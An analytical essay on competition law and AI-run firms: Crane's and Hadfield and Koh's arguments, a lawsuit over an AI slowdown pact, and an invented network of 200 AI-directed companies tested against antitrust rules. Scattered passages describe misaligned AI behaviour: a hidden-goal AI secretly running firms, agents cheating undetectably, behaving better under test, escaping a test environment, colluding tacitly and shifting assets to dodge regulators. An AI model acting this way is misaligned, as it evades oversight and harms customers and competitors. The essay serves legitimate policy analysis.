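where λ is the number by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α is the fraction of the uncoordinated value that she could produce without headquarters. If α is 0.2, central ownership is certain to do better once coordination makes her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. It can also do better below that level, for instance if headquarters' own effort matters much more than the managers'.

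Hayek's objection is that a café is worth little without local knowledge, which only its manager has. Headquarters then gains nothing by owning the building, and the manager should own it. AI weakens the objection by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can copy.

Headquarters must also be able to process what it knows. With N cafés, of which it can handle only K, the condition becomes

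λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α(N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

With a hundred cafés and the same α, λ has to be above about 12 to guarantee that central ownership does better if headquarters can handle only ten cafés. If it can handle all hundred, λ only has to be above about 1.2. This is roughly the difference between a human head office and an AI that directs a hundred companies.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of the shift in retailing. In the 1980s, the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. By one measure, the share of the four largest firms in American retailing has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. But the rise began long before modern AI and has other causes. Much of it comes from chains opening shops in new places, which can raise their national share while giving shoppers in each town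 more choice. So the figures are better evidence of rising aggregate concentration than of rising market power.

Some knowledge may stay local, such as knowledge of rare situations that leave little data, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such exceptions to shrink. Prices could also become less informative in an economy that still has many firms. Hadfield and Koh point out that if people let AI agents shop for them, and the agents share a bias or a seller manipulates them, prices will no longer reflect what people want.

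### Whether anyone can read an AI's goals

A firm that knows what its customers want may still overcharge them. Competition is supposed to prevent this, and courts protect competition by looking at what firms do, because managers' motives are hard to establish. Crane thinks AI reverses this. A regulator can read an AI's "objective function", the mathematical statement of what it should maximise, even though nobody can follow the steps by which the AI reaches a decision. The regulator could check whether the objective is good for society, and it would hardly matter whether the firm behaves "competitively".

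One of his own examples counts against this. He cites research on pricing programs that learn by trial and error. Programs that learned only from the prices they had charged tended towards monopoly prices, while programs that also learned from what other prices would have earned tended towards competitive ones. Both kinds had the same objective, to maximise profit, so an inspector who read only the objective could not have told them apart.

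The claim is weaker still for language models. Hadfield and Koh explain that developers train a model to predict text and then adjust it, using people's ratings or a set of written principles. The resulting goals are opaque, so although AI agents optimise, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They compare the problem to writing a contract, which can never cover every situation. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a model to write code with security holes, and it also began suggesting that users who complained about their spouses hire an assassin, although this was not part of the training objective.

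Crane concedes in a footnote that knowing an AI's objective doesn't make its outputs easy to predict. This concession doesn't go far enough, because the AI may have learned to pursue something other than the objective its developers wrote down. The AI behind the hundred companies, for example, might have innocent written instructions, such as to run each clinic at a profit, and still pursue a different goal.

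Regulators would also struggle to examine the most advanced AI models. Competition authorities can demand a company's documents, but Hadfield and Koh note that developers build these models in secret, that smaller public models are a poor guide to them, and that governments don't yet know what to ask for. Developers might also manipulate what they hand over, much as banks tend to game financial stress tests.

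### What limits the size of a firm

In 1933 the economist Frank Knight observed that the hope of monopoly profit gives every firm a reason to keep expanding. Economists therefore had to explain why one big firm doesn't produce everything. Ronald Coase and others answered that coordination gets more expensive as a firm grows. Information is lost on its way to the top, managers put their own interests first, and some workers do as little as they can.

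Hadfield and Koh argue that these obstacles seem to apply to humans but not to AI. People can only talk so fast, and they know things they can't put into words, whereas AI agents can exchange information almost instantly. Most people would rather not work, but a developer could in principle design agents that never slack off. The agents also produce training data as they work, and a firm can copy any improvement to all of them.

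AI may also help firms spread into new industries. Crane imagines a system that starts by writing insurance, learns to prevent fires, and then builds houses, cars and aeroplanes. Hadfield and Koh describe a theoretical model in which it gradually becomes cheaper to keep different skills inside one firm, and the economy shifts quite suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that each operate in many industries. They add that such firms need not have market power. That outcome looks a lot like the AI with 4% of every market, which competition authorities would mostly ignore.

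All this assumes that the agents do what the firm wants. If their goals are opaque, a firm that employs thousands of them risks disloyalty, as it does with human staff. Hadfield and Koh mention that agents might cheat in ways people can't detect. This risk could make human owners cautious about expanding, but it is a much weaker limit on an AI that directs copies of itself, since copies with the same goals have little reason to cheat one another.

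### Earlier predictions of monopoly

People have predicted the end of competition before. When Congress passed the Sherman Act, leading economists believed that firms with large fixed costs would undercut each other until they were ruined, making monopoly or collusion inevitable. Railroads and pipe makers put this argument to the courts in the 1890s and lost. Similar arguments returned in the mid-twentieth century. In the Alcoa case, Judge Hand answered that Congress had wanted an economy of small competing units "in spite of possible cost".

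Crane replies that in the past the advantages of size ran out fairly early, so courts could break up Standard Oil, and later the telephone company AT&T, without making consumers much worse off. If an AI-run firm keeps getting better as it grows, breaking it up could mean higher prices and fewer new medicines, and voters won't put up with that for long. He also thinks a court would find it much harder to stop a firm from growing than to forbid a merger, and compares the task to telling an elephant to stop growing.

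This is a good reply if the advantages of size continue, but he accepts that they may level off. More data does little to improve a system that already does its job almost perfectly. The advantages of being first may not last either, if a rival can soon train a comparable model.

The OECD's background note describes opposing forces. AI lets a small team do work that used to require a large skilled staff, which lowers the minimum efficient scale, the smallest size at which a firm can produce as cheaply as its bigger rivals. AI also helps customers compare sellers. But small firms may lack the data or computing capacity to use AI well, and large firms may buy up their challengers. The OECD acknowledges that many of its examples come from press reports and are only illustrations.

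Crane and the OECD could both be right, because they are mostly discussing different markets. AI could make it easy to open a dental clinic but very hard to compete with the firms that supply the AI. Thousands of new clinics might then rent AI management from the same three or four suppliers. An authority that counted clinics would see more competition, even though there were fewer independent decision-makers.

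### An ice cream machine on a beach

The remaining assumption is that courts can stop firms from colluding and from shutting out rivals. Crane cites estimates that authorities detect fewer than a fifth of cartels even now, and they would have nothing to detect if programs reached cartel prices without any agreement. The pricing experiments with language models provide some evidence that programs can do this.

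Crane's example of shutting out rivals is an AI-run vending machine that sells ice cream on a beach. Its owner tells the AI to maximise profit but never to charge less than the cost of one more ice cream. The AI learns to drop its price almost to that cost whenever another vendor turns up, and after a while the other vendors stay away. Nobody planned to exclude them and no sale was below cost, so this isn't predatory pricing in the usual sense.

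Such cases should become more common as fixed costs make up more of firms' total costs. Suppose a firm uses an AI to plan deliveries, which costs €10 million a year to run, plus one cent per order, and handles 10 million orders a year. The firm's average total cost is €1.01 per order, but it could charge two cents and still be above its average variable cost, the measure the parties agreed on in *Brooke Group*. A newcomer with the same fixed costs couldn't survive at that price.

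The obscurity of the AI's reasoning matters less than Crane suggests because, as he himself explains, American courts care mainly about the effects of a monopolist's conduct. A judge doesn't need to know why the AI acted as it did to see that the vendors left and the price went back up. The main obstacle is the rule that protects prices above cost. Legislators could change it, at the risk of discouraging ordinary price cuts.

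### Crane's three possible responses

Crane expects authorities to keep enforcing antitrust law for a generation or more, because businesses adopt new technology slowly. Electricity took about forty years to spread, though he expects AI to spread faster. Merger control should last longest, since firms can't merge without signing an agreement. Eventually it would matter less too, because firms that can grow without limit don't need to merge.

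Another response would be to create competition inside the giant firms. Lawmakers would reverse the *Copperweld* rule and require each unit of a firm to have its own AI, instructed to act as though the unit were the whole business. Crane doubts that this would work. The AIs might learn to collude, and units that supply one another might each add a monopoly markup. Suppose a product costs €2 to make and customers buy 10 − P units at a price of €P. A single monopolist would charge €6. If one unit makes the product and another sells it, and each maximises its own profit, the maker charges the seller €6 and the seller charges customers €8. Economic power would also stay with the same owner.

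Crane thinks the most likely response is to regulate the AI's objective directly. Governments have usually controlled monopolies such as electricity companies by letting them charge enough to cover their costs plus a reasonable profit. This gives a company little reason to improve, and it would be very hard to apply to a firm that makes thousands of products with one AI. Under Crane's proposal, the regulator would instead require the AI to create as much total benefit as possible and to divide it between owners, workers and customers by a set formula. He finds a precedent in the exemption in European competition law for agreements that give consumers a fair share of the gains. The regulator might approve each system before a dominant firm could use it, then monitor the results with its own AI.

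The proposal is attractive because a firm would keep part of the benefit from anything it invented. But it assumes that someone can give an AI a goal and be sure that the AI has adopted it. If regulators could do that reliably, a misaligned AI would not be building up companies. Testing how a system behaves, as in the certification scheme for pricing agents, seems more realistic than reading its objective, though an AI might behave better when it detects a test. The proposal also assumes that the firm is giant and visible to everyone, but a regulator would have no reason to ask a small dental clinic for its AI's objective function.

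### Competition between AI developers

Crane expects AI to make competition unnecessary. The European Union's antitrust chief took nearly the opposite view in September 2026, arguing that competition between AI developers is itself a safeguard. There are good reasons to agree. If businesses can choose between several developers, they can stop using one whose models behave badly, and a flaw in one model won't affect every company at once. It would also be harder for one AI to direct much of the economy if other developers' models ran the rest.

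This safeguard depends on the models having different goals and on customers noticing when something is wrong. Competition can also push developers to release models they don't yet understand, which is why some developers have talked about slowing down together.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on a slower pace. He wanted the government to mediate, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for certain safety conversations. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company didn't intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, its policy chief confirmed that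 it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in a federal court in California. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* alleges that the companies broke Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their products more slowly. It seeks triple damages and an injunction. The plaintiffs say the companies made the agreement "in public", and they rely on no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

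The companies could answer that each was only telling the public its own plans. The judge in the coal case accepted a similar argument when he said that joining a climate group was not necessarily a promise to the other members. The weeks of joint work are harder to explain that way, although working together on safety tests is not the same as agreeing to slow down. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, which means estimating how good the chatbots would otherwise have become.

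Good intentions may not help the companies much. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the defence of engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves on the grounds that cheap work would be dangerous. In a passage Crane quotes, the justices said the Sherman Act reflects a judgment that competition brings "not only lower prices, but also better goods and services". Anyone who thinks competition is too dangerous in an industry has to persuade Congress.

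The *Buist* plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies doing that. But Congress has passed no exemption, and Fortune reports that President Donald Trump has rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". It is also reasonable to be wary of an exemption, because rivals who may lawfully discuss how fast to improve their products could easily go on to discuss prices. A waiver for sharing safety test results would carry less of this risk than one for agreeing on release dates.

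Section 1 therefore constrains four companies that coordinate openly for safety more than it constrains a hundred companies whose AIs raise prices without communicating with one another. Section 1 doesn't stop a developer from slowing down alone. Fortune reported that OpenAI paused training for a second time in late September, after its AI agents escaped a secure test environment. But a developer that pauses alone risks losing customers to rivals that don't.

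## A network of AI-run companies put to each test

In this invented example, 200 people each buy one company for $50 million, mostly with borrowed money, for a total of $10 billion. The companies operate in 50 markets, such as dental care in one city or freight on one route. In each market, four of the companies have 8% of sales each, or 32% together, and eight other firms share the remaining 68% equally.

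The network comes in three versions. In the first, central direction, one AI picked all 200 companies and now runs them. In the second, copies of the same AI run the companies and act alike, but the owners have never heard of one another. In the third, the companies have human managers, who follow most of the advice they get from a shared AI supplier.

Nobody has publicly reported a network like this, and the AI-run businesses that reporters have described are small. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff.

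### The results

The table treats the network as if it operated under each country's law in turn.

| Rule | Central direction | Copies acting alike | Shared supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on agreements | Yes, if the companies are separate firms and the owners knew of the arrangement | No, without contact between companies | Yes, if rivals agree, for example by knowingly pooling private data |
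| Monopoly power or dominance | No, 32% is too little | No, 8% each | No, 8% each |
| Collective dominance (Europe) | Unlikely, outsiders have 68% | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Predatory pricing | No, while prices stay above cost | No | No |
| Advance merger notification (US and EU) | No, the deals are too small | No | No |
| American merger law after the purchase | Possibly, if a court treats the purchases as one scheme | No, each buyer has one company | No |
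| British merger review | Possibly, if somebody controls all four companies in a market | No | Only if the provider can influence the companies' policy |
| Shareholdings in rivals | No, nobody owns shares in two of the companies | No | No |
| Shared directors | No, the companies are probably too small | No | No |
| California's pricing law | Only with an agreement or coercion | Only with an agreement or coercion | Only with an agreement or coercion |
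| South Korean group rules | Large enough, but somebody has to be the controller | No | Unlikely |
| Japanese limit on groups | No, no shares link the companies | No | No |
| Israeli licensing rule | Only for state assets and certain licences | No | No |

The network passes American merger notification most easily, because the $133.9 million threshold applies to each acquired business separately, as DLA Piper's *FTC announces 2026 HSR thresholds* confirms. The AI would only have to watch how much it bought from any one seller. If one seller had sold three of the companies together for $150 million, the deal would have crossed the threshold, and the parties might have had to report it.

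The purchases could still be unlawful. If the four companies in a market count as separate firms, they add 4 × 8² = 256 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If they count as one, they add 32² = 1,024 points. The eight outsiders add 8 × 8.5² = 578 points either way, so counting the four as one raises the index by 768, from 834 to 1,602. That is below the 1,800 that marks a highly concentrated market. But the 2023 American guidelines also presume harm when a merged firm has more than 30% of a market and the index rises by more than 100. The fourth purchase in each market meets both conditions if a court treats the four companies as one buyer.

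In Britain, the third purchase would bring the network's share of a market to 24%, just below the 25% that allows a review, and the fourth would take it past that threshold. In South Korea, if the companies' assets are worth the $10 billion (about 14.7 trillion won) that the owners paid, the network is big enough even for the stricter rules on business groups.

The rules on dominance would begin to matter if the network kept buying companies. Buying a fifth company in each market, from among the outsiders with 8.5% each, would bring its share to 40.5%, just past the 40% below which the European Commission thinks dominance unlikely. The network would need nine companies in each market, or 74.5%, to reach the share most American courts require for monopoly power. An AI could avoid both thresholds by stopping at four companies in each market and expanding into a fifty-first market instead.

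### Who answers for the AI's conduct

A company can't escape liability by blaming its software. *Agentic AI*, by Prompers, Ford and colleagues, quotes the European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which compare an algorithm to an employee or consultant. The algorithm "remains under the firm's control", so the firm is liable for what it does. California has a similar rule for harm of any kind. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm by itself, according to *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026).

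These rules determine who is liable once somebody has broken the law, but they don't make anything unlawful. If four copies arrive at the same high price without contact, each company is fully responsible for its own copy's price, but that price is legal. The Commission's comparison also fits poorly when the companies are centrally directed, because the software then controls the firm. The companies would probably still be liable, because each owner chose to hand over the decisions.

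The law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf, supports the same conclusion. Employers are liable for what their employees do within the scope of their work, and *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that an AI cannot be directly liable because the law regards it as property, with no rights or duties. American law mostly treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Hadfield and Koh foresee problems as instructions become vaguer, because a person who appoints an agent is usually liable only for what the agent had real or apparent authority to do. It is hard to say what an owner has authorised by telling an AI to make a million dollars.

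Agency law might also supply the element of knowledge that a case against the 200 owners lacks. Courts generally assume that a company knows what its human agents learn in the course of their work. If judges treated the AI as the agent of all four companies in a market, each company would be assumed to know that its three rivals took orders from the same AI.

The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create a new kind of company managed by an AI agent. The law would presume that the company knows whatever its AI knows or could derive from its training, and that the AI intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts. A federal court applying the Sherman Act would not have to follow these presumptions, but they show that legislators can address an AI-run company's knowledge and intent in a few lines. The presumptions would help less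 against companies run by copies of the same AI. A copy might be able to derive how another copy would set a price, but it couldn't derive from its training that a competitor uses one.

In the 2016 *Eturas* case, the European Court of Justice considered Lithuanian travel agents who may not have read a message sent through their booking software. The agents shared a booking system whose operator capped the discounts they could give. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains that agents could be liable if they knew of the cap and did not publicly distance themselves from it. But the court also held that sending the agents a message about the cap did not by itself prove that they knew. Owners who sign without reading could rely on that part of the ruling, though their signatures would count against them.

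The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks the people in charge of AI agents could be responsible for failing to install safeguards if the agents discuss a cartel. In February 2026, a post on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, urged other agents to form cartels and drew hundreds of comments. The proposed cartel would have traded votes on the forum, so it would not have raised prices for customers. The firm doubts that existing rules are enough when agents don't communicate. It quotes a 2021 paper by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which said it was unclear whether authorities could object to autonomous tacit collusion.

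Ashley Walters, an assistant attorney general for the District of Columbia, sees a risk whenever firms give up their own "independent centers of decision making", even if each uses its own algorithm (Vickers 2026, *Agentic AI poses antitrust risks, DC enforcer says*). On this broader view, all three versions of the network would be suspect. This view describes the harm well, but American courts still require an agreement.

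### Registration and legal personhood

Some researchers want to settle in advance who is responsible for what AI agents do. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to do this. Governments could require every AI agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that answers for it. They could instead make the agents legal persons that people could sue and that would need assets a court could seize.

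Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that almost any rights for AI would end up disempowering people, and they favour human control and registration instead. According to Markovic, they want every company to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it, and every AI agent to carry an ID that links it to a human supervisor. Such a register could help competition authorities a great deal if it also recorded which system runs which company, because the network's 200 entries would then point to one AI. Requiring a human controller would help less, because the network already has 200 identifiable humans, and Hoel and Aguirre admit they don't know how to stop people from taking money to act as the responsible person.

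Legal personhood for AIs would give an authority a defendant. Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", in which a changing collection of AIs would act as one legal person. Ordinary corporations already work like this, and a court can hold one liable even when nobody can tell which employee did wrong. If one A-corp ran all 200 companies, the Korean commission could perhaps name it as the controller.

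But an AI could just as easily use 200 A-corps. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank describes the economic problem with this in a paper summary reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so their owners can split a business into many companies with very little money in each, leaving victims with nobody worth suing. Zucca would add up the liability of all entities under common control and make developers pay for harm from defects in their models. Adding up liability is sensible, but a court would first have to decide what common control means when no shares connect the companies.

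Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. These bans would not affect the network, because each member is an ordinary company, though it takes its instructions from software. A bill in the Ohio General Assembly would go further and void any appointment of an AI as a director or manager, but the network's owners hold those posts themselves.

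PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent lawmakers a bill for a new category of AI-operated business. Delaware's draft, which nobody had formally introduced by mid-November, would begin with a supervised trial. Each company would have a single member, a human or a Delaware business, who would have to keep enough money in it and be able to switch the AI off. Officials could audit the company's records, but the public would learn less. The founding certificate would have to say that an AI manages the company, but it couldn't say which AI, because the draft forbids any information beyond a short list.

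### Companies with no human members

In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), the law professor Shawn Bayern argues that people can already create a company with no humans in it. In his method, a founder forms a limited liability company (LLC) and has it adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a piece of software decides. The founder transfers the software to the company and then resigns, leaving it with no members.

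The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects that courts would not let a company continue after its last member had left. Bayern replies that the founder can avoid the question by forming two companies, making each a member of the other, and leaving both. The founder could also stay on as a member but write the agreement so that nobody can ever get the approvals needed to change it. Only one state has to allow such a company, because the others normally accept the law of the state where a company was formed.

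In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts that the method works and finds it alarming. LoPucki argues that such companies would do best in crime, because nobody can imprison them, and that they could move to another state or country to escape regulation. American states would also struggle to find them, since most will register a company without asking who controls it.

Officials seem less sure that the method works. According to Government Technology, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI commission that an AI could be used to buy companies but probably not to start an LLC, because the rules require too many "human touches". Nobody has tested Bayern's reading in a leading case, but a network could do without it if 200 people were willing to sign.

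Under competition law, a company without members is still a company, and a court can fine it. But a court would count the firms differently. American judges would probably treat the network's companies as separate while their owners can still take back control. If there are no owners, nobody can, and the companies start to look like subsidiaries of one parent. The ban on agreements would then no longer apply between them. Removing the humans might therefore improve the network's legal position, at least in markets where its combined share is small.

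### How an authority would prove common direction

Cartel investigators depend heavily on insiders. Under a leniency programme, the first company to confess escapes prosecution or a fine, so every member has to worry that another will confess first. In 2025 the U.S. Justice Department also began offering individual informants rewards of 15% to 30% of the criminal fine. In August 2026 a jury convicted an Oklahoma company and two people who worked there of rigging bids for erosion control on road projects. Morrison Foerster reports that the scheme had run for more than five years and that four other people had pleaded guilty before the verdict.

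The department's Daniel Glad expects this approach to work for pricing software too, because engineers, data scientists, salespeople and executives each see part of what a program does, so more people can report it. His argument is persuasive when companies share a supplier. But if one AI directs all 200 companies, it may be the only party that knows about all of them, and it has no co-conspirator who might confess first. The person most likely to report it would be an engineer at the firm that hosts the system. If the companies are instead run by copies of an AI that act alike, nobody has anything to confess.

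Even human cartels mostly go undetected. Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard studied American cartels that prosecutors caught between 1961 and 1988. They calculated from how long the cartels had lasted that the chance of getting caught in any one year was at most 13% to 17%. At 15% a year, a cartel has a 44% chance of going undetected for five years (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). Peter Ormosi later studied European cases with a method that ecologists use to count wild animals, and concluded that authorities discover less than a fifth of the firms in cartels. Both estimates are based on detected cartels, so they are limited evidence about a kind that has never been found.

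Some authorities use software to look for suspicious patterns instead of waiting for a witness. South Korea's competition commission has scored public tenders for signs of bid-rigging since 2006, and a statistical screen led the Swiss authority to a cartel of road builders. Screens often look for prices that vary too little. In a 2006 study of frozen perch sold to the American military, Rosa Abrantes-Metz and colleagues found that when a bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation of prices more than tripled. They also looked for unusually low price variation among petrol stations in Louisville, Kentucky, and found no suspicious group.

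A screen like this would probably flag markets where the network's prices had frozen. But an investigator couldn't use it to work out who had frozen them, since all three versions of the network can produce the same prices.

To identify central direction, an investigator would need a reaction that separate copies could not produce. Suppose a customer who is helping the authority privately asks one haulier for a quote on a large contract. Within the hour, a second haulier, which has heard nothing about the contract, raises its price on the same route. Once could be chance, but if it happened twenty times, the two hauliers would almost certainly be sharing information. (A shared supplier that pools data could cause the same reaction, so the authority would still have to find out which it was.)

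The AI's own records would be the best evidence, if an authority could obtain and understand them. Markovic notes that reasoning logs could run to millions or billions of documents, and that some developers are training models to reason in forms that people find harder to read. An investigator might do better with routine records that show which server sent the instructions and who paid for that server.

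Ownership records would not help much. In 2021 Congress required companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Even a full register would correctly list the network's 200 owners as 200 different people.

### What a court could order

A fine would be the simplest remedy, but it might change the network's prices and still leave AI in charge of setting them. In Europe the limit is 10% of a firm's yearly turnover, so if each company has yearly sales of $40 million, its fine can't exceed $4 million. Suppose collusion earns a company an extra $1 million a year for five years. If the chance of getting caught is 56%, the expected fine is at most about $2.2 million, against a gain of $5 million. Claims for damages would narrow the gap, but an AI doing this calculation would still have a reason to collude. Human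 managers can also be sent to prison for collusion, at least in the United States, but an AI can't.

The limit would be $800 million if the Commission counted all 200 companies as one firm, but that would matter only if the network conspired with an outsider or abused a dominant position.

There is little to break up in the network, because the companies already have different owners. The 1911 decree against Standard Oil at least created separate managers. Here a court could order the owners of three companies in each market to sell to outsiders, which would mean 150 sales. But the companies would still not make separate decisions if the buyers used the same AI instead of bringing in their own managers. The order would therefore have to cover how the new owners run their companies, which is much more than judges normally want to supervise.

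A court could instead forbid the companies to share a running system and require each to use its own copy of the model, with separate records and no contact with the other copies. This would help by keeping each copy from using rivals' private data, which is close to what the RealPage settlement requires. But it would only replace central direction with copies that act alike. In the pricing experiments, separate copies of some models kept prices high without contact. If the original AI had a hidden goal, every copy would presumably have it too.

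Requiring different models would go further. Four developers could each supply one company in every market, so each developer's model would run 50 companies worth $2.5 billion, with 8% of every market. The order would divide the network's economic power by four without ending it. It might do little for customers, since mixing models did not reliably lower prices in the experiments. A judge would also have to decide when two models are different enough. Anyone can download and modify an open model, so two products with different names may be closely related.

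There are better reasons than prices for the companies to use different AI agents. Hadfield and Koh point out that copies of the same agent in many firms can all make the same mistake at once. They compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when share values fell by about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. They also warn that a developer could profit by selling agents that are good at keeping prices high. This would be harder if no developer could supply more than one of the four companies.

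The surest way to separate the companies' pricing decisions would be to put a different person in charge of prices at each company and ban common software for a few years. Customers would lose any savings from the AI, and the order would be hard to enforce because a manager could still consult a chatbot at home. Giving a human the final say may not be enough, since Atlantic City's hotels allegedly accepted nine in ten of a program's prices even though their staff were free to refuse them.

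Any of these orders would also have to work despite the network's response. Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of AI-run companies registered in the Marshall Islands. When regulators pursue one, Markovic explains, the group goes to court, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies and sets up new companies to hold them. The judges who broke up Standard Oil guarded against a similar manoeuvre. An American injunction today also binds anyone who knows of it and actively helps a defendant evade it, so it would cover the people who sign for the new companies if they knew about the order.
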